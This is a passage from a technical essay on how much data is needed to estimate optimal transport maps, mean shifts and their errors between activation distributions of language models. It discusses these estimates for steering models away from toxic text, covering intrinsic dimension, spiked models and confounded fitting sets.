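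T₀ can also fail the conditions altogether. If P fills a ball and Q consists of two separate balls, T₀ has to tear P along a plane, and points on opposite sides of the plane land far apart even if they started close together. Non-toxic texts that form separate groups, such as code and conversation, might produce such a tear. Balakrishnan and colleagues report a weaker bound, due to Alex Delalande and Quentin Mérigot, that holds even when T₀ has tears. When P is known and reasonably regular, this bound limits the squared error to order n^(−1/(3d)). In ten dimensions, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data at the rate n^(−2/d) and about a billion times as much at the rate n^(−1/(3d)). Whether the weaker bound can be improved is an open question.

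### What more derivatives buy

Additional smoothness allows faster rates, because a smooth map cannot change much between neighbouring samples. Hütter and Rigollet considered maps with α bounded derivatives on the unit cube, for α of at least 1, and kept the conditions on stretching. They proved that no estimator has a worst-case risk of smaller order than the larger of

n^(−2α/(2α − 2 + d)) and 1/n,

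and that one estimator achieves this up to a factor of (log n)². Setting α = 1 gives n^(−2/d), so the nearest-neighbour estimator is optimal, up to a logarithm, when nothing is known beyond the limits on stretching.

The lower bound comes from maps that differ by small bumps. The construction starts with the uniform distribution on the cube and the identity map, divides the cube into m^d cells, and in each cell either adds a bump to φ₀ or leaves it unchanged. A bump can change the map by at most about m^(−α) if the map is to keep α bounded derivatives. The samples depend on the map only through the density of Q, which depends on the map's derivative and changes by about m^(−(α − 1)). Detecting the bumps requires n · m^(−2(α − 1)) to be about as large as the number of cells, m^d. If m is slightly too large for that, every estimator gets many bumps wrong. The critical value is m = n^(1/(2α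 − 2 + d)), and substituting it into the squared error m^(−2α) gives the stated rate.

At the width of Gemma-2-2B, halving the squared error requires 2^(1 + 2,302/(2α)) times as much data. The table gives this factor and the value of the rate at 700 samples, omitting constants.

| Derivatives α | Exponent of 1/n | Rate at n = 700 | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.994 | about 10^347 times |
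| 2 | 0.0017 | 0.989 | about 10^173 times |
| 10 | 0.0086 | 0.945 | about 10^35 times |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.59 | about 5,800 times |
| 1,151 | 0.50 | 0.038 | 4 times |

A second derivative makes practically no difference. Smoothness helps only when α is a substantial fraction of d, and reaching the rate n^(−1/2) takes 1,151 derivatives.

Assuming a thousand bounded derivatives can be reasonable, since a map that only shifts and rescales has derivatives of every order, and all of them beyond the first are 0. But the theorem covers every map with that many bounded derivatives, including extremely complicated ones. A general polynomial of degree 100 in 2,304 variables has about 10^179 coefficients. The unspecified constants, which depend on d and α, may therefore be large enough to cancel any improvement from the exponent. A developer who believes that the true map is simple would do better to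 fit only simple maps than to assume many derivatives.

The theorem is also about very large samples. With 700 samples and 2,304 dimensions, the critical m in the lower-bound construction is 1.003, so there are too few samples to divide each side of the cube in two. As with Wasserstein distances, the rate alone does not determine how large the error is with 700 samples.

### Computing a smooth estimate

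The estimator of Hütter and Rigollet is mainly a theoretical benchmark. Muzellec, Vacher and colleagues point out in *Near-optimal estimation of smooth transport maps with kernel sums-of-squares* (2021) that it requires a projection onto smooth, strongly convex functions, which is NP-hard. They proposed an estimator computable in polynomial time, and Vacher, Muzellec and colleagues improved its guarantees in *Optimal Estimation of Smooth Transport Maps with Kernel SoS* (2024).

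The approach builds on the dual form of optimal transport, which looks for two functions f and g such that

f(x) + g(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖²/2 for every pair (x, y).

Enforcing the inequality only at sampled pairs is easy, but it loses the benefit of smoothness, and the error in the transport cost goes back to about n^(−1/d) however smooth f and g are. Instead, one can write the gap between the two sides as a sum of squares of smooth functions, which cannot be negative anywhere. The gap is required to equal this sum only at the sampled pairs, and smoothness limits how far the two can differ elsewhere.

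When α is large enough, the estimator reaches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. Its running time grows roughly as n^5, or about 10^14 operations for 700 samples, which is feasible. The statistical guarantees are much less promising for activations. The theory requires more than d + 2 derivatives, which is over 2,306 for Gemma-2-2B, and by the paper's formula the estimator matches the minimax rate only with about 6,200 or more. Vacher and colleagues also warn that the constants in their bounds may grow exponentially with the dimension. Their experiments used two, four and eight dimensions.

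### Maps with infinitely many coordinates

A different kind of smoothness can remove the dimension from the rate. Ponnoprat and Imaizumi (2025), in *Minimax Rates of Estimation for Optimal Transport Map between Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*, studied data with infinitely many coordinates, such as whole temperature curves. For a class of twice-differentiable maps, they found that the best possible risk falls only as a power of log n. If the risk fell as 1/log n, halving it would require squaring the sample size, for example from 700 to 490,000.

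Under a stronger condition, they obtained the rate n^(−2/(2 + r)), up to logarithmic factors, where r measures the map's roughness. Their upper bound assumes that r is at most 2/3, so the risk falls at least as fast as n^(−3/4), up to the same factors.

The condition limits how much the map may depend on each coordinate. The displacement T₀(x) − x can be written as a sum of waves along the coordinates. A wave whose frequency along coordinate i is about 2^s may have an amplitude of at most order 2^(−a_i · s), where a_i must grow at least in proportion to i. With a_i = 2i, even the slowest wave along the 25th coordinate can have an amplitude of only about 10^(−15), so the displacement depends noticeably on only a couple of dozen of the data's infinitely many coordinates.

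In simulations with 100 samples, the relative error did not grow as Ponnoprat and Imaizumi raised the number of coordinates from 10 to 1,000. They had built the simulated maps to depend less and less on later coordinates, so this confirms the theory but doesn't show that real data behave the same way. The coordinates of an activation have no natural order of importance, so the result could apply to steering only if the map's dependence decayed as quickly along some other set of directions.

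### Confidence in the map at one input

A developer cannot measure the risk of a fitted map on held-out data, as in regression, because no toxic text comes with the correct answer, T₀(x), to compare with T̂(x).

Held-out texts can still rank candidate maps. For a map that is the gradient of a convex function φ, let S(φ) be the average of φ over P plus the average of φ* over Q. Balakrishnan and colleagues show that S is smallest at φ₀ and that S(φ) − S(φ₀) is comparable to the map's average squared error. For constant shifts, the difference is exactly half that error. Because S is a sum of averages, the error in estimating it from n samples shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension. When the true map is one of M candidates, the resulting bound on the selected map's squared error grows only as √(log M). A developer can therefore tell which of two shifts is closer to T₀, but not how close either is,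 because S(φ₀) is unknown.

Getting a confidence interval for T₀(x) at a particular x is harder still. In several dimensions and without regularization, Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a pointwise limit theorem for only one restrictive setting, in which the developer knows P exactly, the densities are smooth and positive, and the data lie on a flat torus (a cube whose opposite faces are joined so that it has no boundary). Activations do not lie on a torus. Even in that setting, if the densities have s derivatives, the width of the interval shrinks more slowly than n^(−(s + 1)/(2s + d)). For s = 3 and d = 2,304, that expression is still 0.989 at 700 samples.

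The usual way to build a confidence band for the whole map, from the limiting distribution of its scaled error, also fails. Kono (2026), in *Central Limit Theorems for Optimal Transport Functionals*, studied maps from a known smooth distribution to the empirical measure of n target samples. The error was measured by its average square. In two or more dimensions, any growing factor that keeps the scaled error from growing without bound makes it shrink to zero, so there is no limiting distribution that could give a band.

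Single-number summaries of the map are easier to estimate than the map itself. Kono proved that estimates of quantities such as the squared W2 distance and smoothly weighted averages of the map are asymptotically normal, and that bootstrap confidence intervals for them are valid, but only in two and three dimensions. The proof approximates the estimated summary by a sample average, with a remainder about as large as the map's squared error. This remainder must be much smaller than 1/√n, and because the squared error shrinks at the rate n^(−2/d), d must be less than 4.

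Even if we knew the risk, we would know little about the error on any one input. The average squared error is 1 if the error is 1 on every text, but also if it is 10 on one text in a hundred and zero on the rest. The average also covers only texts drawn from P, so it gives no guarantee for styles of prompt that are rare or absent in the fitting data.

Discontinuities in the map make such concentrated errors likely. Suppose that non-toxic activations form two equally common clusters 10 apart, and that the developer knows P and the shape of both clusters but has to estimate their shares from 700 texts. The estimated share of a cluster will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, so the fitted map sends about 2 percent of toxic texts to the wrong cluster. The average squared error is only about 2, but each of those texts ends up about 10 away from where the optimal map would put it. They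 all lie close to the boundary between texts bound for different clusters, which the developer can't locate exactly from the sample.

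## Which dimension counts: ambient, intrinsic or shared subspace

The rates for distances and maps are too slow to be useful when d is the ambient dimension, which is the width of the activation vector (2,304 for Gemma-2-2B). The width is the right d only if activations vary substantially in every direction. They might instead lie near a set of much lower intrinsic dimension. Or they might vary in every direction, while the activations for toxic and non-toxic texts differ along only a few.

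### Dimension depends on scale

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, measure dimension by counting balls. The covering number N_ε of a set is the smallest number of balls of diameter ε that together cover it. The dimension of the set at scale ε is

log N_ε / log(1/ε),

in units that make the whole set at most 1 across. Ten balls of diameter 0.1 cover a line of length 1, so the line has dimension 1 at that scale. A ribbon 1 long and 0.01 wide also takes only about ten such balls. With balls of diameter 0.001 it takes about 15,000, which gives a dimension of 1.4, and the value approaches 2 as the balls shrink further.

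The sampling error depends on these counts, not on the ambient dimension. If P is spread evenly over a smooth surface of dimension k, with k above 2, the W1 error of n samples falls at essentially the rate n^(−1/k). In the staged coupling behind the n^(−1/d) bound, only occupied cubes add to the error, because a cube without any mass has no surplus to move. Halving the side of the cubes multiplies the number of occupied ones by about 2^k instead of 2^d, which is why k replaces d in the exponent.

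Real data rarely lie exactly on such a surface. Weed and Bach prove that if every point of P is within ε of a k-dimensional set, the error still falls at the fast rate until n reaches about (3ε)^(−k). For k = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is 41 million samples. The slow ambient rate can apply only beyond that point, so the rate at realistic sample sizes may be much better than the asymptotic one. Data in m tight clusters are an even easier case. The error at first falls as √(m/n), because the sample only has to match each cluster's share of the distribution.

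But small deviations add up over thousands of coordinates. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of 2,304 coordinates moves a point by about 0.048, and for k = 5 the fast rate then lasts only until about 16,000 samples. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the point moves by about 0.48, and the theorem gives no fast phase.

The constants in Weed and Bach's bound are also large, about 60 for W1 and k = 5. W1 cannot exceed 1 on a set of diameter 1, so the bound is uninformative below about 800 million samples. The theorem shows that low-dimensional data can converge faster than the worst-case rate, but it gives no usable error bound for 700 texts.

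### Measurements on language models

Most measurements of intrinsic dimension in language models use distances between neighbouring activations. The TwoNN estimator takes the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In k dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows as r^k, so the second neighbour is more than t times as far away as the first with probability t^(−k). For t = 2, this probability is one half on a line and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. TwoNN returns the k that best fits the observed ratios. A variant called GRIDE uses more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, so it measures the dimension at a coarser scale.

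*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) applied three such estimators to 28 open models with widths from 768 to 4,096, using activations at the last token of multiple-choice questions. The estimates ranged from roughly 5 to 38 and peaked in the middle layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak TwoNN estimates of about 19 to 22 in six smaller models, or 1 to 3 percent of their widths.

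Longer texts seem to have a higher intrinsic dimension. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B. The estimates were highest for passages of 100 words and lowest for sentences of 8 to 13 words, but all were orders of magnitude below the models' widths.

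If these figures are roughly right, the rates should use a dimension smaller than the width, though it may still be too large for the samples that developers use. The table gives n^(−1/k), without constants, for the two sizes of fitting set in the steering experiments.

| Dimension k | 32 samples | 700 samples | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.52 | about 1,000 times |
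| 20 | 0.84 | 0.72 | about a million times |

Collecting more texts is a realistic way to improve an estimate at k = 5 but not at k = 20, which is a typical peak value in these studies.

The estimates also tend to be too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the amount by which nearest-neighbour estimators fall short rises steeply with the true dimension. For a standard Gaussian in 2,304 dimensions, TwoNN gives only about 250 with 700 points and about 300 with 10,000. Baroni and colleagues suspect that one of their data sets gave a lower estimate because it was smaller.

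This bias alone does not explain values near 20, since activations that varied equally in all directions would still give values in the hundreds. Uneven variance could explain them, because directions with little variance barely affect the distances between neighbours. An estimate of 20 is therefore compatible with slight variation along hundreds of other directions, and the difference between harmful and harmless text could lie in any of those.

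Schulte and Rügamer also object that the estimates do not measure intrinsic dimension. Each layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, so it cannot raise the dimension in the strict sense, which is defined as a limit at ever finer scales. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The strict dimension is 0 at every layer, because token sequences of finite length produce only countably many activations.

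This objection matters less for transport, because a sample of 700 texts reveals only coarse structure. The relevant dimension is therefore the one at coarse scales, and layers can raise it. If a layer stretches the ribbon from a width of 0.01 to a width of 1, its dimension at scale 0.1 rises from about 1 to about 2. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the estimates as a sign of how evenly the variance is spread over directions. The entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which measures that spread directly, rises and falls across the layers in nearly the same way as the estimates.

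The estimated dimension can depend as much on the choice of texts as on the model. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that nouns have a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in Qwen3-8B. The order reversed when they matched the two classes in frequency and limited each to 25 different words. Activations taken at the same word form a cluster, so an estimator that uses fewer neighbours than there are examples of each word measures how one word varies with context. With more neighbours, it measures how the words differ from one another. A developer who finds that toxic texts have a lower dimension than non-toxic ones may therefore only have found that the toxic texts end in fewer different words.

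All of these studies used the activation at the last token, whereas Activation Transport averages over tokens, and averaging could change the dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the dimension of the cloud of tokens within a single prompt. How that dimension varies across layers helps distinguish malicious from benign prompts, but the error of a sample of texts depends on a different dimension.

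A developer could measure the sampling error more directly. In *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport*, Genans and Wintenberger (2026) take n points as a reference set, draw fresh points from P, and average the transport cost from each fresh point to its nearest reference point. They prove that this average estimates the smallest transport cost between P and any reweighting of the n points. How fast the average falls as n grows gives the dimension at the scale the sample can resolve. The dimension is about 5 if doubling the reference set shortens the average distance by 13 percent, and about 20 if the reduction is 3.4 percent. Genans and Wintenberger tested the method on synthetic data and images, but it isn't specific to either.

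They also cite a result that the error of an estimated distance depends on the smaller of the two intrinsic dimensions. This could help if toxic texts form a much narrower class than non-toxic ones.

### Distributions that differ in only a few directions

P and Q can both have high intrinsic dimension and still be easy to compare. In the spiked transport model of Niles-Weed and Rigollet, a toxic activation is X + Z and a non-toxic one is Y + Z. X and Y lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, called the spike. Z is perpendicular to the spike, has the same distribution for both kinds of text, and is independent of X and Y. The optimal map then changes only the part of each activation inside the spike.

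If the developer knew the spike, projecting both samples onto it would turn the task into a k-dimensional one. Since the spike is unknown, Niles-Weed and Rigollet search for it. Their estimator, Wasserstein projection pursuit, computes the distance between the projected samples for every k-dimensional subspace and takes the largest value. For W2 and k above 4, its expected error is at most a constant that depends on k times

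σ · (n^(−1/k) + √(d log n / n)),

where σ measures the spread of the data in a single direction. The ambient dimension now appears only under a square root, which is the price of searching for the spike.

No estimator can avoid a term of order σ√(d/n), even for k = 1. The proof compares a standard Gaussian with one that has slightly more variance along a single unknown direction. With too few samples, some direction will appear to have extra variance by chance, and no test can reliably distinguish this from real extra variance.

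At d = 2,304 and n = 700, √(d/n) is 1.8, so the error can be as large as the spread of the data along a direction. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 takes about 230,000 texts per side. That is demanding but feasible, unlike the 10^2,304 samples required by the worst-case rate.

For two samples of 700 from the same Gaussian, the plug-in W2 distance was about 66. Projection pursuit with k = 1 gives at least 2.6, because it maximizes over all directions, including the one that joins the two sample means. This is much closer to the true distance of zero, but a developer could still mistake it for a real difference.

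Steering also requires finding the spike itself, since an edit in the wrong subspace changes the wrong features. For k = 1, Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that projection pursuit finds the right direction if n is large compared with d and the distributions are far enough apart. For larger k, they guarantee only that the estimated and true subspaces nearly share at least one direction. *Learning Elastic Costs to Shape Monge Displacements* (2023) cites a theorem by Vincent Divol and colleagues that, if the developer knows P exactly, the squared error of the estimated map falls as a power of n with an exponent proportional to 1/k.

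Nobody knows how to carry out projection pursuit efficiently in general, because there are too many subspaces to try. Niles-Weed and Rigollet conjecture that every fast algorithm suffers from the curse of dimensionality, even under the spiked model. Their evidence concerns algorithms that query only averages of chosen functions, never individual samples, a class that includes most common machine learning methods. For k = 1, such an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d to estimate W1 to an accuracy of order 1/√d, even if each answer is as accurate as an average over exponentially many samples.

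This is again a worst case. If the means of P and Q differ, their difference lies in the spike and can be detected with a simple average. The computational obstacle matters when P and Q differ but have the same means and other simple averages.

Real text may not fit the model. If insults are more common in texts about politics, toxic and non-toxic activations will also differ along directions that encode the subject. Niles-Weed and Rigollet allow Z to have slightly different distributions for the two kinds of text, in which case the W2 distance between those distributions adds to the error bound. But they still assume that Z is independent of the part inside the spike. This assumption fails if, for example, toxicity takes a different form in political texts than in reviews.

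### The danger of principal components

Principal component analysis takes little compute and can reduce the dimension before fitting a map. It keeps the few directions along which the data vary most, but P and Q may differ along other directions.

Suppose activations have two independent coordinates. The first has variance 100 and the same distribution for toxic and non-toxic texts. The second has variance 1 within each class, with mean 0 for toxic texts and mean 3 for non-toxic ones. In an even mixture, the first coordinate carries 97 percent of the variance, so a developer might well keep only that one. The projected distributions are then identical, so the distance between them is 0 instead of 3 and the best map between them changes nothing. If both coordinates are normally distributed within each class, a classifier using only the discarded coordinate could label 93 percent of texts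 correctly. The difference in means would have to exceed about 20 for the first principal component to capture it.

This danger remains even when the intrinsic dimension is low. A curved set of dimension 20 can bend through all 2,304 directions, so 20 principal components may not capture it.

Some methods apply the same technique to differences between paired toxic and non-toxic activations. In the example, this fails for random pairs, whose differences have a mean square of 200 along the first coordinate and 11 along the second. It works if the paired activations are similar enough in content that their first coordinates have a correlation above about 0.95.

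Even with toxic and non-toxic pairs, the method can be unreliable. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) extracted the leading direction at each layer and looked up the words it corresponds to in the model's vocabulary. Most of these words were toxic in the middle layers, but not in the lower or upper ones.

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) avoids the problem by selecting directions for their effect on toxicity instead of their variance. It computes the gradient of a toxicity measure with respect to the final-layer activations and keeps the directions along which these gradients are largest. In the two-coordinate example, this would select the second coordinate if later computation used it to produce toxic text. The resulting subspace may omit directions along which the two distributions differ but which have less effect on toxicity.

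The leading components sometimes show a difference. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) plotted Llama 3 8B's activations for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts along these components, and the two sets formed separate clusters. Principal components can therefore be adequate for some models and prompts, but a developer has to check this each time, and the discarded components may contain further differences even when the clusters are visibly separate.

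### Is the difference between harmful and harmless text low-dimensional?

Several experiments have found single directions that separate the two kinds of text well. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learned one direction per layer in four families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The activations of harmful prompts had almost no component along these directions in the early layers and an increasingly large one through the middle and late layers, while the component for benign prompts stayed near zero on average. This makes the directions useful for detection, but it does not establish the spiked model with k = 1, which also requires the two distributions to agree in all the remaining directions.

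In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers, or probes, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each of 55 categories of harm, such as weapons or employment scams. In all layers but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the combined squared length of the 55 probe vectors. This looks like strong evidence that harmfulness is nearly one-dimensional.

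But each probe compared ten harmful prompts with ten safe ones, and the safe prompts all came from one general instruction data set. The shared direction may partly encode differences between the data sets, such as question style. On harmful and safe prompts from other sources, average accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent.

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still highly accurate, so one direction per category does not contain the whole difference.

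Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, are more sceptical. They found that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping subspaces in Llama and Qwen models, and they argue that no linear subspace isolates safety. Their overlap measure compares the directions that contain most of each set's energy (the sum of squares). In the two-coordinate example, keeping 90 percent of the energy selects only the first coordinate for both kinds of text, so the overlap is perfect even though the means differ by 3. The spiked model also predicts heavy overlap, since P and Q share everything outside the spike. The result is still evidence against defences that delete a high-variance subspace in the hope of removing only harmful content.

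A better test would be to choose k directions using one set of texts, remove them from the activations of new texts, and train a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless texts using what remains. The harmful and harmless texts should match in subject, length and source, or the classifier may succeed by detecting those differences instead. If the classifier does no better than chance, any remaining difference between harmful and harmless texts is at least hard to detect. The smallest k for which this happens is an estimate of the spike's dimension.

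A second check would test whether the removed part of an activation is independent of the remainder, by combining the removed part from one harmful text with the remainder from another. If a classifier can tell these combinations from real activations, the two parts are dependent and the spiked model fails.

Shah and colleagues came close to running the first test for k = 1 when they retrained their probes, and the difference remained. Current evidence therefore supports the view that a few directions carry much of the difference, but it doesn't set an upper limit on k.

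## Mean shifts and full affine maps

To steer with the difference of means, a developer has to estimate only the means of P and Q. A full affine map also corrects differences in spread and correlation, but estimating it takes far more data.

### The shift as an optimal map

Suppose that P and Q are Gaussians with means m_P and m_Q and the same covariance matrix. Adding m_Q − m_P to every activation turns P into Q, because a shift changes the mean without changing the covariance. This shift is the gradient of the convex function ‖x‖²/2 + ⟨m_Q − m_P, x⟩, so by Brenier's theorem it is the optimal transport map.

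*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* concludes that difference-of-means steering implicitly assumes two Gaussians with equal covariance, but the paper's proof works for distributions of any shape, including clustered ones, as long as Q is a shifted copy of P.

The shift has a justification even when Q is not a copy of P. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves that the shift moves activations the least in mean square among all affine maps x → Wx + b that give the steered toxic activations the same mean as the non-toxic ones. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a related result for paired texts, that adding the average difference brings unwanted activations closer in mean square to their wanted partners than adding any other constant vector.

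Several other popular methods also estimate a single vector. Representation engineering (RepE) takes the first principal component of the paired differences, and inference-time intervention (ITI) takes the weights of a linear classifier. Im and Li compared both with the average difference on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours such as willingness to be corrected. Mean accuracy was 75 percent with the average difference, 57 percent with ITI and 53 percent with RepE.

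All these methods estimate only d numbers per layer, so the exponential lower bounds for general transport maps do not apply to them.

### The error in the difference of means

Let v be the true difference of means and v̂ the difference between the averages of n toxic and n non-toxic texts, all independent. The average of n draws has 1/n of the variance of a single draw in every coordinate. Adding up the coordinates and the two samples gives

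E‖v̂ − v‖² = (tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q)/n,

where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices and the trace, tr, is the sum of the variances. The formula is exact for every n and requires no Gaussian assumption.

For steering, the direction of v̂ often matters more than its length, because developers usually tune the strength separately. The cosine of the angle between v̂ and v measures how well the directions agree, with 1 for parallel and 0 for perpendicular vectors. In high dimensions the error is nearly perpendicular to v, since only a small part of it can fall along any single direction. By Pythagoras' theorem,

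cosine ≈ ‖v‖ / √(‖v‖² + (tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q)/n).

In this example, d = 2,304, every coordinate has a variance of 1, and the true shift has length 12. The last column of the table covers the case where each toxic text has a non-toxic partner on the same subject and the partners' activations have a correlation of 0.9 in every coordinate. Subtracting one partner's activations from the other's then removes 90 percent of the squared error.

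| Texts per side | Expected squared error | Cosine | Cosine with matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 144 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 46 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 700 | 6.6 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

With 32 unpaired texts per side, the squared error is 144, the same as leaving the activations unchanged. The fitted vector moves activations about 12 units in the right direction, but also about 12 units in an irrelevant one. How much damage this does depends on how later layers respond. Halving the vector would reduce the squared error to 72 without changing the cosine.

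A smaller mean shift takes more data to estimate. If the true shift had length 3 instead of 12, the cosine between the estimated and true shifts would be only 0.24 with 32 unpaired texts per side and 0.76 with 700.

A developer can estimate the cosine from the fitting data, because both traces are sums of variances. Let E be the estimate of (tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q)/n. The squared length of v̂ exceeds that of v by about E, so the cosine is approximately √(1 − E/‖v̂‖²). In the example with 32 texts, ‖v̂‖² is about 288 and E is about 144, which gives a cosine of about 0.71. No comparable check exists for a general transport map.

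### Effective rank

Real activations vary much more along some directions than along others. A common summary is the effective rank, which Balakrishnan and colleagues define as

r(Σ) = tr Σ / λ_max(Σ),

where λ_max is the largest variance along any direction. It equals d if all directions have the same variance and 1 if only one direction varies. The expected squared error of the shift is then (λ_max(Σ_P) · r(Σ_P) + λ_max(Σ_Q) · r(Σ_Q))/n, so the effective rank takes the place of d.

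Suppose the variances along successive directions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/2,304. The effective rank is then only 8.3. With 32 texts per side, the squared error of the estimated shift is 0.52. If the true shift has length 2, its cosine with the estimate is 0.94. If all the variances were 1, the cosine would be 0.16.

But a low effective rank does not guarantee an accurate shift. If 2,303 coordinates have variance 1 and the last one has variance 2,304, the effective rank falls to 2 because the largest variance has grown. The trace doubles, however, and so does the squared error. For the shift of length 12 and 32 texts per side, the cosine drops from 0.71 to 0.58. The trace divided by n‖v‖² determines the cosine, so a developer should report this ratio alongside the effective rank.

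The error is also concentrated in the coordinates where activations vary most. Here half of it is in the last coordinate, where v̂ is typically off by about 12. If that coordinate encodes the subject of a text, the fitted vector will push the model towards some arbitrary subject.

### Dependent tokens

Developers sometimes estimate the means from every token instead of one activation per text. This makes the sample look much larger than it is, because tokens from the same text share its subject and style.

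Suppose there are N texts of m tokens each, and that any two tokens from the same text have correlation ρ. The average over all Nm tokens is then as accurate as an average over

n_eff = Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tokens. With 32 texts of 50 tokens and ρ = 0.2, the 1,600 tokens are worth 148 independent ones. Longer texts could never raise this above N/ρ, or 160, whereas doubling the number of texts would double it.

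The correlation ρ probably differs between directions. Grammatical features change from word to word, so averaging over a text removes most of their variation. A text's topic persists throughout, so its ρ is close to 1 and n_eff is close to N. If the texts share a template or come from the same conversation, n_eff is even smaller.

### Confounded fitting sets

More data reduces only the random part of the error. Suppose 90 percent of the non-toxic texts and 30 percent of the toxic ones are about cooking, and that the activations of cooking texts lie 20 units from the others. The difference of means then contains a cooking component of (0.9 − 0.3) × 20 = 12, however many texts the developer collects. If the true shift also has length 12 and is perpendicular to the cooking component, the cosine between the difference of means and the true shift stays at 0.71.

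Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For each of ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they built two fitting sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90 percent of its examples from one topic. They measured each concept's displacement from the average of all class means. With the skewed set, the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score was 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix.

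Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), filters the vector before use. For each class c, S_c is the average of hhᵀ over its activations h, measured from the common centre. CCS computes

A = S_target − r · (average of S_c over the other classes)

and keeps the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. Along these directions, the target class has a large mean square compared with the other classes. CCS projects the displacement onto them and adds the result at one layer. A topic that varies across all the classes contributes to both terms of A, so the projection tends to remove it. In the planted test, the cosine with the topic direction fell to 0.07 and the score was 0.543. Deleting the known topic direction by hand gave 0.583.

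Xenos and colleagues then compared CCS with six other steering methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and four benchmarks, and CCS scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On Gemma-2-9B, CCS scored 0.84 on AxBench, against 0.48 for the plain difference of means. Instructing the model in the prompt scored 1.03. The researchers tuned k and r separately for each concept, but CCS with k fixed at 32 and r at 1 still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations.

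The projection can also remove sampling noise. If a developer fixed in advance 32 directions whose span contained the true shift, the expected squared error in the unit-variance example would be 64/n instead of 4,608/n. With 32 texts per side, the cosine would rise from 0.71 to 0.99. But CCS chooses its directions from the same data, and the target's S_c includes the noisy displacement itself, so some noise will remain. Xenos and colleagues warn that the S_c matrices become unreliable when examples are very scarce.

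*Steering by Influence* instead changes the weights of the fitting examples because, it argues, a uniform average mixes in unrelated concepts and weak examples. The method uses a set of prompts, each with one completion that contains the concept and one that does not. It estimates how much training on a given fitting example would make the model favour the completion with the concept. An example's weight grows exponentially with this influence score, and the weights differ by layer. The paper reports better results than unweighted activation transport on reducing toxicity, inducing concepts and increasing truthfulness.

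Unequal weights make an average less precise. An average with weights w_i that sum to 1 is only as precise as a uniform average of 1/Σw_i² examples. If the standardized scores follow a bell curve and each example's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, a weighted average of 700 examples is about as precise as a uniform average of 260. In the unit-variance example, weighting one side like this raises the squared error from 6.6 to about 12. Weighting is still worthwhile if it removes a bias that contributes more error than this increase.

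### What a shift misses

Suppose one coordinate measures references to a group of people and another measures anger. Each has mean 0 and variance 1 in both toxic and non-toxic text, but their correlation is 0.8 in toxic text and −0.8 in non-toxic text. If the distributions are Gaussian, both coordinates are above average in 40 percent of toxic texts and 10 percent of non-toxic ones. Mean matching does not reduce the 40 percent, because the means are already equal and the shift is zero.

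For Gaussians with any invertible covariances, the optimal map is

T₀(x) = m_Q + A(x − m_P), where A = Σ_P^(−1/2) (Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_P^(−1/2).

Multiplying out AΣ_P A gives Σ_Q, so the map produces the right covariance. A is also symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so T₀ is the gradient of a convex function and therefore optimal. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, point out that the formula also gives the optimal map for non-Gaussian distributions whenever some affine map with a symmetric, positive definite matrix turns P into Q.

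In the example, A divides the sum of the two coordinates by 3 and multiplies their difference by 3. This exactly reverses the correlation.

The squared W2 distance between two Gaussians splits into two parts:

W2² = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + tr Σ_P + tr Σ_Q − 2 tr((Σ_P^(1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(1/2))^(1/2)).

The last three terms sum to the squared Bures distance between the covariances. This sum also equals the average squared gap between the best shift and T₀, so it is the approximation error of mean matching. In the two-coordinate example, this error is 1.6.

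Small differences in spread can add up to a large approximation error. If each of 2,304 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 in toxic text and 1.1 in non-toxic text, the squared Bures distance is 2,304 × 0.1² ≈ 23. This is more than three times the error from estimating the mean shift with 700 texts.

### Why the covariance needs far more data

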